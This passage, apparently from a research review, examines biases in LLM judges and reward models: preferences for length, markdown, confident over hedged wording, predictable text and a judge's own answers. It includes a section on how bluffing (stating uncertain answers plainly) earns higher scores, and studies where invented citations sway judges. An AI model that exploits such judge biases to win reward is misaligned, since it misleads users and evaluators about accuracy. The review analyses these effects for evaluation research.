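Norman and colleagues say that their measure follows Dubois and colleagues, but it is a plain correlation. Unlike the AlpacaEval regression of Dubois and colleagues, it does not adjust the estimated effect of length for the strength of each model or the difficulty of each instruction.

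### The same judges with padded answers

Soumik tested five judges on rewritten answers instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions about mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. It then expanded each answer with elaboration but no new facts, which raised the average length from 64 words to 178. Each judge could choose either version or declare a tie, which Soumik treats as the correct verdict. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. With no ties, a score of +0.44 means the longer version won 72% of the time.

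All five judges are also among the 21 that Norman and colleagues audited. The table gives both results, along with Soumik's equivalent score for preferring markdown formatting to plain prose.

| Judge | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Length score (Soumik) | Formatting score (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
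| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The judges are the same, so newer judges cannot explain the difference. The treatment of answer order also cannot explain much of Soumik's result. Soumik's baseline test showed each length pair in only one order, with the longer version first in 34 of the 50 pairs, but these judges had almost no preference for the first answer when the two were identical.

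The type of pair probably matters more. A slight preference can decide between Soumik's nearly identical versions, as in other counterfactual pairs, but in MT-Bench one answer is often clearly better and length rarely matters. If a tenth of the MT-Bench pairs were close enough for length to decide, and Llama favoured the longer answer in those pairs as strongly as it did in Soumik's, the longer answer would win about 52% of all pairs, assuming length is otherwise unrelated to quality. The correlation would then be roughly 0.04, which is much closer to zero than +0.44 but still well above the reported 0.0011. Chance or the cancelling of the two orders could account for the remaining difference.

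The instructions also differed. Norman and colleagues used one fixed template and turned off or limited models' built-in reasoning, while Soumik's baseline prompt asked each judge for a verdict with reasons. The limits on reasoning may have affected the Gemini models, but not Llama 3.3, which has no built-in reasoning and shows the largest gap between the two studies.

Soumik's test used 50 pairs, which is enough to detect a strong preference but too few to detect a weak one. If a judge rarely declares a tie, the margin of error is about ±0.28. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly above zero, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is borderline. Claude's −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs, so it is weak evidence that Claude prefers short answers.

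In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted the original as the longer answer, so in nearly a third of the test the longer answer contained no padding. An earlier scoring method had a worse flaw because it mixed up an answer's position with its length. One passage in the revised paper still states that all five judges preferred concise answers, which the corrected scores contradict.

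No people compared the padded and unpadded answers. If readers also preferred 178 words to 64, Llama's +0.44 would partly match human preference. People mostly chose the shorter version in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, but those were different answers with different edits.

Soumik added a second test to check that the judges could recognise a complete answer. It paired 25 full answers, averaging 485 words, with copies cut to about 40% of their length. The judges chose the full answer 88% to 100% of the time. A judge that preferred longer answers regardless of content would do equally well, so this test cannot detect length bias. It does show that Claude and GPT-4o, which did not favour padding, still reward length when it adds content.

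### Formatting

Four of the five judges clearly preferred markdown, and in every judge except Llama this preference was stronger than any preference about length. The markdown scores are more reliable than the length scores because the judges saw each of the 50 formatting pairs in both orders.

The preference for markdown depended heavily on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored +1.00 on mathematics, choosing the markdown version every time. On creative writing, Gemini scored +0.25 and Claude scored zero, while GPT-4o preferred plain prose, at −0.45. Some of the preference may be reasonable, because headings and lists can make a calculation easier to follow but usually add little to a story.

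The human evidence on this is limited. The two annotators, one of them Soumik, chose markdown 57% of the time on average but agreed on only 53% of the 30 pairs, about what chance would produce. A third annotator chose the first response every time, and Soumik excluded that annotator's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a much stronger human preference for lists, about as strong as that of the reward models they tested. A judge's preference for formatting could therefore be a bias on Soumik's answers but match human taste on theirs. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging them, which avoids the question when the aim is to compare content.

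### Prompts and procedures meant to reduce bias

Soumik also tested nine ways of running a judge, including the plain baseline prompt. The main alternatives were:

- judging each pair in both orders and declaring a tie if the verdicts differ
- scoring each answer on a rubric of accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning
- analysing the answers step by step before giving a verdict
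- combining all three of these

Other versions took a majority vote over several calls, used judges from different companies, or supplied a reference answer.

On 400 MT-Bench pairs, the combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. It made almost no difference to agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. Some of Flash's improvement may come from declaring more ties, since its tie rate rose from 4% to 16%, closer to the human rate of 24%.

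Ties lower accuracy when one answer is clearly better. Soumik tested this on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. Judging in both orders reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, because correct verdicts became ties whenever the second run gave a different result. On the same pairs, step-by-step analysis raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%.

None of these methods reliably reduced the preference for length, and some increased it:

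| Judge | Baseline | Step-by-step analysis | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may lead the judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. GPT-4o went from neutral to moderately preferring longer answers even though the answers had not changed, so a length score reflects both the judge and its prompt. The method that moved Claude towards longer answers also made it agree with people more often on MT-Bench, so higher overall agreement does not guarantee less length bias.

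Step-by-step analysis reduced the preference for markdown from +0.68 to +0.49 in Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined method lost most of this benefit. With it, Claude's preference was +0.73, slightly stronger than with no correction.

### Verdicts that change after a rewrite

GPT-4o looks far more sensitive to length in *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a preprint by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University. The researchers first search disagreements between people and LLM judges for features that might explain the judges' choices. Then, in cases where the judge and people agreed, they rewrite the answers to change one feature and measure how often the judge's choice changes.

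EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a study that drew on 1,830 cases from five public datasets in which unanimous human assessments conflicted with the judge. GPT-4o changed its verdict in 36.6% of the tests that altered answer length. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists changed 39.4% of its verdicts. The average effect across the judges was 28.6% for list rewrites, 15.4% for a professional tone and 8.3% for technical jargon.

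The 36.6% reversal rate is consistent with Soumik's score of −0.04 for the same model, because a reversal rate counts changed verdicts in both directions. A judge can therefore react strongly to changes in length without consistently favouring long answers. If changing the lengths in 100 pairs moves 18 verdicts towards the longer answer and 18 towards the shorter one, the reversal rate is 36% but the net preference for length is zero.

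A length bias will therefore raise the reversal rate, but the rate can also be high without one, because any rewrite can tip a close decision in either direction. Starting only with cases where the judge agreed with people makes this harder to see, because every reversal then moves away from the original human choice. Some reversals may be correct, since shortening an answer can remove the part that made it better. It would be useful to measure the reversal rate after rewording the same answers at the same length. If that rate were 30%, length would explain little of the 36.6%, and if it were 5%, length would explain most of it.

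*Auditing the Judge* also proposes a correction similar to length-controlled AlpacaEval. It uses a regression to estimate how much each feature affects the judge, then subtracts that amount from individual verdicts without retraining the model. The correction removed about 31.8% of the shifts that the researchers attributed to bias.

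## Hedged and confident answers

In most controlled tests on factual questions, automated judges give an answer a lower score when it expresses doubt, even if the answer is correct. Some judges of image descriptions and medical advice give higher scores to cautious wording. It is often said that automated judges reward hedging, but this claim is hard to test as it stands because people use "hedging" for three different things. The table shows an example of each in answers to the question of when the Channel Tunnel opened (1994).

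| Manner | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | The Channel Tunnel opened in 1994. |
| Vague | The Channel Tunnel opened in the late twentieth century, after many years of planning. |
| Verbal hedge | I think the Channel Tunnel opened in 1994, but I'm not certain. |
| Stated confidence | The Channel Tunnel opened in 1994. Confidence: 6 out of 10. |

A vague answer gives a reader less to check. A verbal hedge leaves the claim intact, so a reader can still check whether 1994 is right. A stated confidence can be checked over many answers, because a model that writes "6 out of 10" a hundred times should be right about 60 times. A judge may favour one of these three forms and penalise another. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose vague answers more often than people did, but they might treat "I think" differently.

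### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added confidence scores to answers from RewardBench, which pairs a better (chosen) answer with a worse (rejected) one. They made each counterfactual pair from two copies of the same answer, one ending with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. A prompt explained that the number rated confidence in the answer.

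The reward models consistently favoured the copy of an answer with the high confidence score, whether the answer was chosen or rejected. This is reasonable for a good answer, but a low score is more accurate for a bad one. When the researchers attached high confidence scores to the rejected answers and low scores to the chosen ones, the models picked the rejected answer much more often than before. The bias was weaker without the explanatory prompt.

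Preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores, so the models probably did not learn this preference directly from annotators. They may have learned to favour an assured tone and extended that to the scores, although the study did not test this.

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured its expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A model whose stated confidence is always 90% but whose accuracy is 60% has an error of 0.30.

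The table gives results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The last column shows the model's average confidence, calculated as its accuracy plus its calibration error. This calculation assumes the model was overconfident at every confidence level it used.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.1% | 0.461 | 87% |
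| Ordinary PPO | 46.5% | 0.425 | 89% |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 44.1% | 0.548 | 99% |
| PPO-M (corrected reward model) | 47.0% | 0.399 | 87% |
| PPO-C (corrected reward calculation) | 44.6% | 0.349 | 79% |

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but their figures for this model are mixed. When it answered without explaining its reasoning, its calibration error fell on four of six datasets. Ordinary training did not ask for confidence scores, so the reward model's preference for high scores rarely applied. When a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a score, calibration error rose on five of the six datasets. On TruthfulQA, the model became almost certain of its answers while getting more than half of them wrong. Confidence can also rise when trainers penalise a different feature, as it did in *Reward Bias Substitution*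 when they penalised length.

The first repair, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on four copies of each pair: the chosen answer with high and low confidence, and the rejected answer with high and low confidence. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss applied twice:

−log P(chosen with high preferred to chosen with low) − log P(rejected with low preferred to rejected with high)

The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score:

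reward = r + 2 · (r − m) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer with its confidence line removed, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. When m is 1, an answer that scores 2 receives 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.4 if it states 20%. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.8 at 90% and 0.6 at 20%. High confidence therefore helps only when an answer scores above the running average.

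Both repairs, PPO-M and PPO-C, reduced calibration error below its starting level on all six datasets, with little change in general chat ability. But PPO-M relies on which answer the dataset marks as chosen, and PPO-C relies on the reward model's own score. Neither uses known correct answers, so a fluent mistake that scores well still gets a higher reward when it is stated confidently.

A model's calibration error can also fall without its stated confidence becoming a better guide to which answers are correct. The main change after PPO-C was lower stated confidence in all answers. A correct TruthfulQA answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 49% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 55% before reinforcement learning.

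### Correct answers with uncertain wording

Fein and colleagues tested how five reward models respond to hedging by comparing "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". They argue that a capable reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five models instead preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

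The repair that the researchers used for length bias also reduced the bias in how reward models judge hedged and confident answers, but it did not reduce the bias towards agreeing with a mistaken user. After the repair, the reward models tended to prefer plain wording on questions they could judge correctly and hedged wording on questions they got wrong.

For LLM judges, the most detailed study is *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). It used 823 pairs of answers to instructions, with one correct and one incorrect in each pair. GPT-4o added common expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", or certainty, such as "very confidently", and people checked that the wording was natural and the correct answer was still clear. Five judges saw each pair in both orders, without a reference answer. The table shows how often they chose the correct answer.

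| Judge | Both plain | Correct hedged, wrong plain | Correct hedged, wrong emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.3% |

Judges chose some wrong answers over correct ones because of their wording. Llama 3 8B did this so often that its accuracy fell below chance, while GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only five points. Every judge was slightly more accurate when the wrong answer was emphatic than when it was plain. The judges penalised "very confidently" too, though less than "I'm not sure", so they most favoured plain statements that didn't mention certainty.

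A judge's penalty for expressions of doubt can reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, they won 22.8% of the time.

The study also tested judges that had a reference answer, and some still penalised hedges. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged. Some of the hedges may have looked like refusals, since one began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". Human judges with the same kind of reference were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. This shows that people can ignore a hedge when they have the correct answer, but not how they judge hedged answers without a reference.

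### Newer judges on factual questions

Newer judges are less likely to prefer a confident incorrect answer to a hedged correct one. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite 500 correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. It added phrases such as "It is definitively established that" to the incorrect answers and "It is possible that" to the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

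The study doesn't report the judges' accuracy on the same answers before rewriting, so some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with tone. Warning the judges about confident wording raised Gemma's accuracy to 96.4% and gpt-oss-120b's to 96.0%. That gain is hard to interpret because the hedged answer was always correct, so a judge could improve just by favoring hedged answers. TruthfulQA is also an old public test, and judges that have already learned its answers have less need to rely on tone.

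False authority lowered accuracy much more than a confident tone did. When the incorrect answers cited invented studies and institutions, Claude's accuracy was 78.8%, gpt-oss-120b's was 71.2% and Gemma's was 51.0%.

The prompt also affects how much an assertive tone changes the judge's verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate more assertive shifted the probability of the judge's verdict by 0.04 to 0.11 under ordinary prompting. One alternative prompting method reduced the shift to 0.02 or less, while another increased it to 0.08 to 0.14. The study attributes the increase to criteria such as fluency and authority, on which an assertive answer easily scores well.

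### Images, safety and medical advice

Judges of image descriptions can favour hedges. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) edited 96 answers that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave to questions about pictures. They used fixed rules to change "there is" to "there appears to be", add an opening such as "Based on the visual information in the image", and add a closing sentence with no real content. The average score rose by 0.20 when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge, and by 0.17 when either Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.5 was.

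All three edits were made together, so the judges may have been rewarding the extra length or the opening phrase. The effect on detecting errors was small, with the judges flagging one to three fewer of the 96 answers for describing things not in the image.

Liang and colleagues found more direct evidence in VLFeedback, a dataset of image answers rated by GPT-4V. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. Most of that difference came from repeated hedging, since the shares of answers with at least one hedge were closer, at 60.6% for preferred answers and 55.5% for rejected ones.

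The researchers then trained LLaVA on such pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. LLaVA's answers contained 2.3 times as many hedges as before. When the researchers instead labelled pairs by how closely the concepts in each answer matched those in the image, the preferred and rejected answers had nearly the same number of hedges.

Medical advice also tends to score higher when it is worded cautiously. *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026) analysed 876 responses and found that each additional hedging phrase was associated with about 2.4 more points on a 15-point safety score. This is only a correlation, so safer answers may contain more hedges, or the hedges themselves may raise the score.

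Apologies can also influence safety judges. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which surface features, especially apologetic language, flipped safety preferences by up to 98%. But an apology expresses regret or politeness, not necessarily doubt about a fact.

### Why the direction changes

The judge's instructions account for some of the difference. *MIRA* (2026), which uses GPT-5.4-mini to judge medical answers, treats repeated disclaimers as intrusive and has a separate scale for them. A judge following that rubric would mark down an answer that says "this is not medical advice" at the start, middle and end, while one looking only for dangerous advice could reward the repetition. A judge checking image descriptions for false claims might also be more lenient towards "there appears to be a dog" than "there is a dog".

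Judges can also give different weight to the same quality. *JudgeProfile* found that when two LLM judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. Two judges could therefore agree that an answer is more cautious but disagree about whether that makes it better.

A judge that cannot check a fact has some reason to distrust a hedged answer. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2% of the time. If a judge compares a hedged answer with an unhedged one and knows only that exactly one is correct, the unhedged answer is the correct one about 73% of the time, assuming those error rates apply independently.

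But hedging was a poor guide to individual errors, since 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. It also stops being useful once training rewards unhedged answers, because a model can drop "I think" without becoming more accurate. Tests that insert hedges into correct answers also remove the link between hedging and error, so a judge that marks down hedged answers will fail these tests, even though that rule works on ordinary answers.

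People also treat hedges as a sign that an answer may be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people working on a shared task with an AI system accepted 59% of its wrong turns when there were no hedges, and 34% when the researchers had added hedges to exactly those turns. In another condition, the hedges followed a measure of the system's own uncertainty. Some fell on correct turns, and people rated those turns as less likely to be correct. If annotators respond in the same way, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to penalize hedging.

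Opinion questions need a separate test because an answer can be balanced without being hedged. "Economists disagree about rent control" takes no side, but it is a confident factual claim. A judge might reward it for balance and still penalise the hedged version, "I think economists disagree about rent control".

### When bluffing pays

A model that is unsure of an answer can state it plainly, which is a bluff, or hedge it. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, a the number of points a hedge costs when the answer is right, and b the number it saves when the answer is wrong. Bluffing gives the higher expected score when:

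p · a > (1 − p) · b

If a and b are both positive, this means p must be greater than b / (a + b).

Suppose a judge gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and deducts 2 points for any hedge. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 3 points if it bluffs and 1 point if it hedges. Because the judge deducts the same 2 points whether the answer is right or wrong, bluffing scores higher at every level of confidence. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had the same fault, since they scored wrong answers higher when those answers weren't hedged.

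A second judge gives a plain answer 10 points if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, and a hedged answer 8 or −4. Hedging therefore lowers the score by 2 points when the answer is right and raises it by 6 when it is wrong, so a plain answer scores higher on average only if the model is more than 75% sure. At 30%, a plain answer averages −4 points and a hedged one −0.4.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) applies the same idea to the choice between answering and saying "I don't know". A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. Answering has the higher expected score when the model's confidence is above λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% if λ is 1 and about 99% if λ is 100. If a judge deducted half a point for "I don't know", the 50% threshold would fall to 25%, and the model would score higher by making many more guesses.

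A judge can penalise confident errors more than hedged ones only if it can identify wrong answers. If a reference-free judge can't tell that a date given for the Channel Tunnel's opening is wrong, it can't apply a larger penalty when the date is stated without hedging. Any general penalty for expressing doubt then encourages bluffing.

The opposite problem arises when hedging doesn't lower the reward for correct answers but reduces the penalty for errors. The model then benefits from hedging everything it is not completely sure of. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, discourages this by penalizing uncertain phrases above a limit that rises with caption length. One phrase over the limit reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by about 39%.

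## Familiar and typical wording

Automated judges often give higher scores to text they find predictable, and a model usually finds its own writing predictable. This is the main evidence for the complaint that such judges reward bland prose. The complaint conflates preferences for probable wording, for the judge's own answers and for conventional ideas. The evidence is strongest for probable wording. Much of the apparent preference for a judge's own answers shrinks or disappears when researchers account for the quality of those answers.

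### Perplexity

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it does this for tokens, which can be parts of words.) Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicted a text. For N words with probabilities p(1) to p(N):

perplexity = [p(1) · p(2) · … · p(N)]^(−1/N)

Suppose someone asks for a metaphor about time, and a model gives the four words of "Time is a river" the probabilities 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been picked from four equally likely options. If the last word is instead "pickpocket", with a probability of 1/1,024, the product is 1/65,536 and the perplexity is 16.

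Correct grammar and correct facts are easier to predict than errors, so a sentence with low perplexity is not necessarily bland. Perplexity also depends on the model used to measure it. Because models mostly generate words to which they assign high probability, a judge that favoured low perplexity would tend to favour its own answers, even without recognising them.

### Self-preference as a taste for predictable text

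Two studies from early 2024 found that LLM judges overrate predictable text. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compared judges' scores with human scores on two tasks, correcting grammar and describing data in words, and found the bias in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found that the summaries GPT-4 scored highest had lower perplexity than those experts scored highest. GPT-4 also scored summaries lower when the source document was less predictable, but the experts' scores showed no such effect. Stureborg and colleagues suggested that self-preference was part of a wider "familiarity bias".

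Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed this into a full explanation of self-preference. They had eight models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where people had already voted, and measured each judge's bias as:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, if people did) − P(judge picks the other answer, if people did)

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 94.5% of them. They preferred the other answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 42.5% of them. The difference, 0.520, was the largest among the eight judges. Three judges had negative differences, meaning they undervalued their own answers.

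This measure can make a fair judge look biased when the judge's own answers are usually better. Suppose GPT-4 is the judge and its answer is truly better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, people identify the better answer 90% of the time, and the judge does so 95% of the time, whoever wrote it. People then pick the other answer in 140 pairs and are wrong in 95 of them. The judge rightly disagrees with most of these 140 votes, so its bias score is 0.61, higher than GPT-4's real score.

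To test the role of perplexity, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Most of the six open models they tested chose the more predictable answer more often, and in four this tendency was stronger than in people. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also showed this tendency. At a given difference in perplexity, most of the judges chose an answer about equally often whether they or another model had written it. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists because judges prefer familiar text.

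They could not test this on GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score, because they had no access to its perplexities. One open model, oasst-pythia-12b, also fits the explanation poorly. It favoured low perplexity more than people did and had lower perplexity on its own answers, yet it slightly undervalued them.

A rival explanation for self-preference is that judges recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that self-preference in summarisation rose with a model's ability to recognise its own summaries. A comment on a forum post about the paper offers a simpler reason. A model that wrongly believes a dose should be 10 mg will write 10 mg when answering and mark it correct when judging, whether or not it recognises the text or finds the wording familiar.

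### Later tests of the perplexity explanation

Newer studies support part of the explanation. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined judges' preference for answers from their own model family, such as a developer's series of models. The judges' average log-probabilities correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for same-family answers and 4 for others. When the researchers added this difference to a regression that already adjusted for quality, style and length, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. But they note that familiarity may also reflect quality that a judge values, so part of that 61% may not be bias.

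Some self-preference remains among highly predictable answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted answers into four groups by the judge's perplexity and calculated a self-preference ratio, where a value above 1 means the judge favours itself. In the group with the lowest perplexity, which holds the most predictable answers, the ratio was 1.48 on a coding test and only 1.03 on a health test. The 1.48 does not rule out perplexity as a cause, because a judge's own answers may still be the most predictable within that group. On the coding test, the ratio reached 1.88 for answers the judge recognised as its own, which gives some support to the explanation that recognition contributes to self-preference.

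Predictability also leaves much of a judge's choice unexplained. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges comparing answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variance. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

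### Dictionary definitions

The largest recent figure for self-preference is 73.3 percentage points, for one of four language models judging dictionary definitions. *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026) collected definitions from five established English dictionaries and the four models, then had the same models judge 8,000 pairs with the sources hidden.

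The comparison was blind, so a displayed name or reputation cannot explain the result. A preference for long answers is also unlikely to explain it, because the models' definitions were shorter than the dictionaries'. But all the judges were language models, so the result does not show whether they were biased or the models' definitions were better. A model's definition may be clearer than one dictionary editors wrote for print.

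A judge that usually chooses its own definitions does not necessarily have a preference specific to its own writing. Suppose a judge chooses its own definitions over a dictionary's 90% of the time. If the other three judges choose those same definitions 85% of the time, only 5 percentage points are specific to the judge that wrote them, and the rest reflects a taste or standard of quality that all four share. The judges' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.357, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, so they shared some preferences but far from all.

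Position also influenced the judges, who chose the first definition 65.7% of the time. This would inflate self-preference only if a judge's own definitions came first more often. Testing the perplexity explanation would require measuring each judge's perplexity on every definition. Famous dictionary entries might also have low perplexity, because models may have seen them many times in training.

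### Better answers and uncertain judges

A strong model may favour its own answers because they are right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* and found that much of capable models' self-preference was justified. But capable models favoured their own wrong answers more strongly than weaker models did.

Even when a judge chooses its own wrong answer, authorship may not be the reason, because a model that cannot solve a problem often cannot tell which of two solutions is correct. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's worse answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. The table gives some of their results on AlpacaEval's instructions, where three other language models decided which answer was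 worse.

| Judge | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | +6.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | +22.9 |

The smallest Qwen model was close to guessing and showed no preference for itself. The largest made far fewer mistakes, but about half of its tendency to choose its own worse answer was specific to its own answers. About half of the self-preference findings in four reproduced studies lost statistical significance under this control. Roytburg and colleagues also found limited evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces the bias, although Chen and colleagues had reported that it does.

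Other recent experiments find little or no general self-preference:

- *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) compared which models wrote texts with which models chose them. The models shared a taste for machine-written text but had no detectable extra preference for their own. The paper also cites work by Yang and colleagues on 20 judges and pairs of equal quality, in which eight judges favoured themselves and nine did the opposite.
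- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that self-preference disappeared after adjusting for quality and leaving out two of ten judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. On originality, the remaining judges were harder on their own work.
- Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November, had models trained to have different characters judge the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or family only slightly.

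Garg's result illustrates that judges can have different preferences without favouring their own writing. A judge with a gloomy character might give cheerful stories lower scores, even when a model from its own family wrote them.

Medical answers are an exception to this pattern. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. The judges also favoured answers from their own family by about the same amount. Showing them the authors' names reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding names would not have helped. Shared medical beliefs could explain this favouritism as easily as familiar wording, since related models are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

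Rewriting answers can reduce self-preference when style contributes to it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the gap between the score a judge gives its own answer and a "gold" score for the answer's true quality, and names writing style as one influence on that gap. According to the review of earlier work in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rewriting both answers in one style cuts self-preference measured against gold judgments by a third to a half.

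### Typicality bias in human choices

A reward model can learn from people to favour predictable text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators have a typicality bias, meaning they tend to choose conventional text because it is easier to process and feels more familiar. The paper uses this bias to explain mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving the same few answers. In one example, a model asked five times for a joke about cars told the same joke each time.

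Their formula splits the reward for an answer y to a request x into usefulness and typicality:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is its probability under a base model (a language model before preference training), and ε is noise. The weight α is positive if people favour typical text. Training then maximises the reward minus β times the KL penalty. Without the typicality term, the best policy multiplies each base probability by exp(r_true / β). The extra term raises the base probability to a higher power:

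π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 60% of its responses, a weaver in 30% and a pickpocket in 10%, and all three metaphors are equally good. If α is zero, training doesn't change these shares. If α equals β, γ is 2, so training squares each share and rescales the results to total 100%, giving 78%, 20% and 2%. Typicality acts as a tiebreaker, so the loss of variety should be greatest for requests with many equally good answers. A more useful but less typical answer can still win if its advantage in r_true is large enough.

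Zhang and colleagues tested for a positive α in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the answer that was more predictable to a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival had about a 59% chance of the higher rating. In four other preference datasets, the chosen answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time.

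Those extra datasets are weaker evidence about what people prefer. GPT-4 rated the answers in one of them, UltraFeedback, and the pairs were not matched for correctness. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, grammar or relevance, and a muddled answer is both less helpful and less predictable. Some of the measured α may therefore reflect a sensible preference for clear writing.

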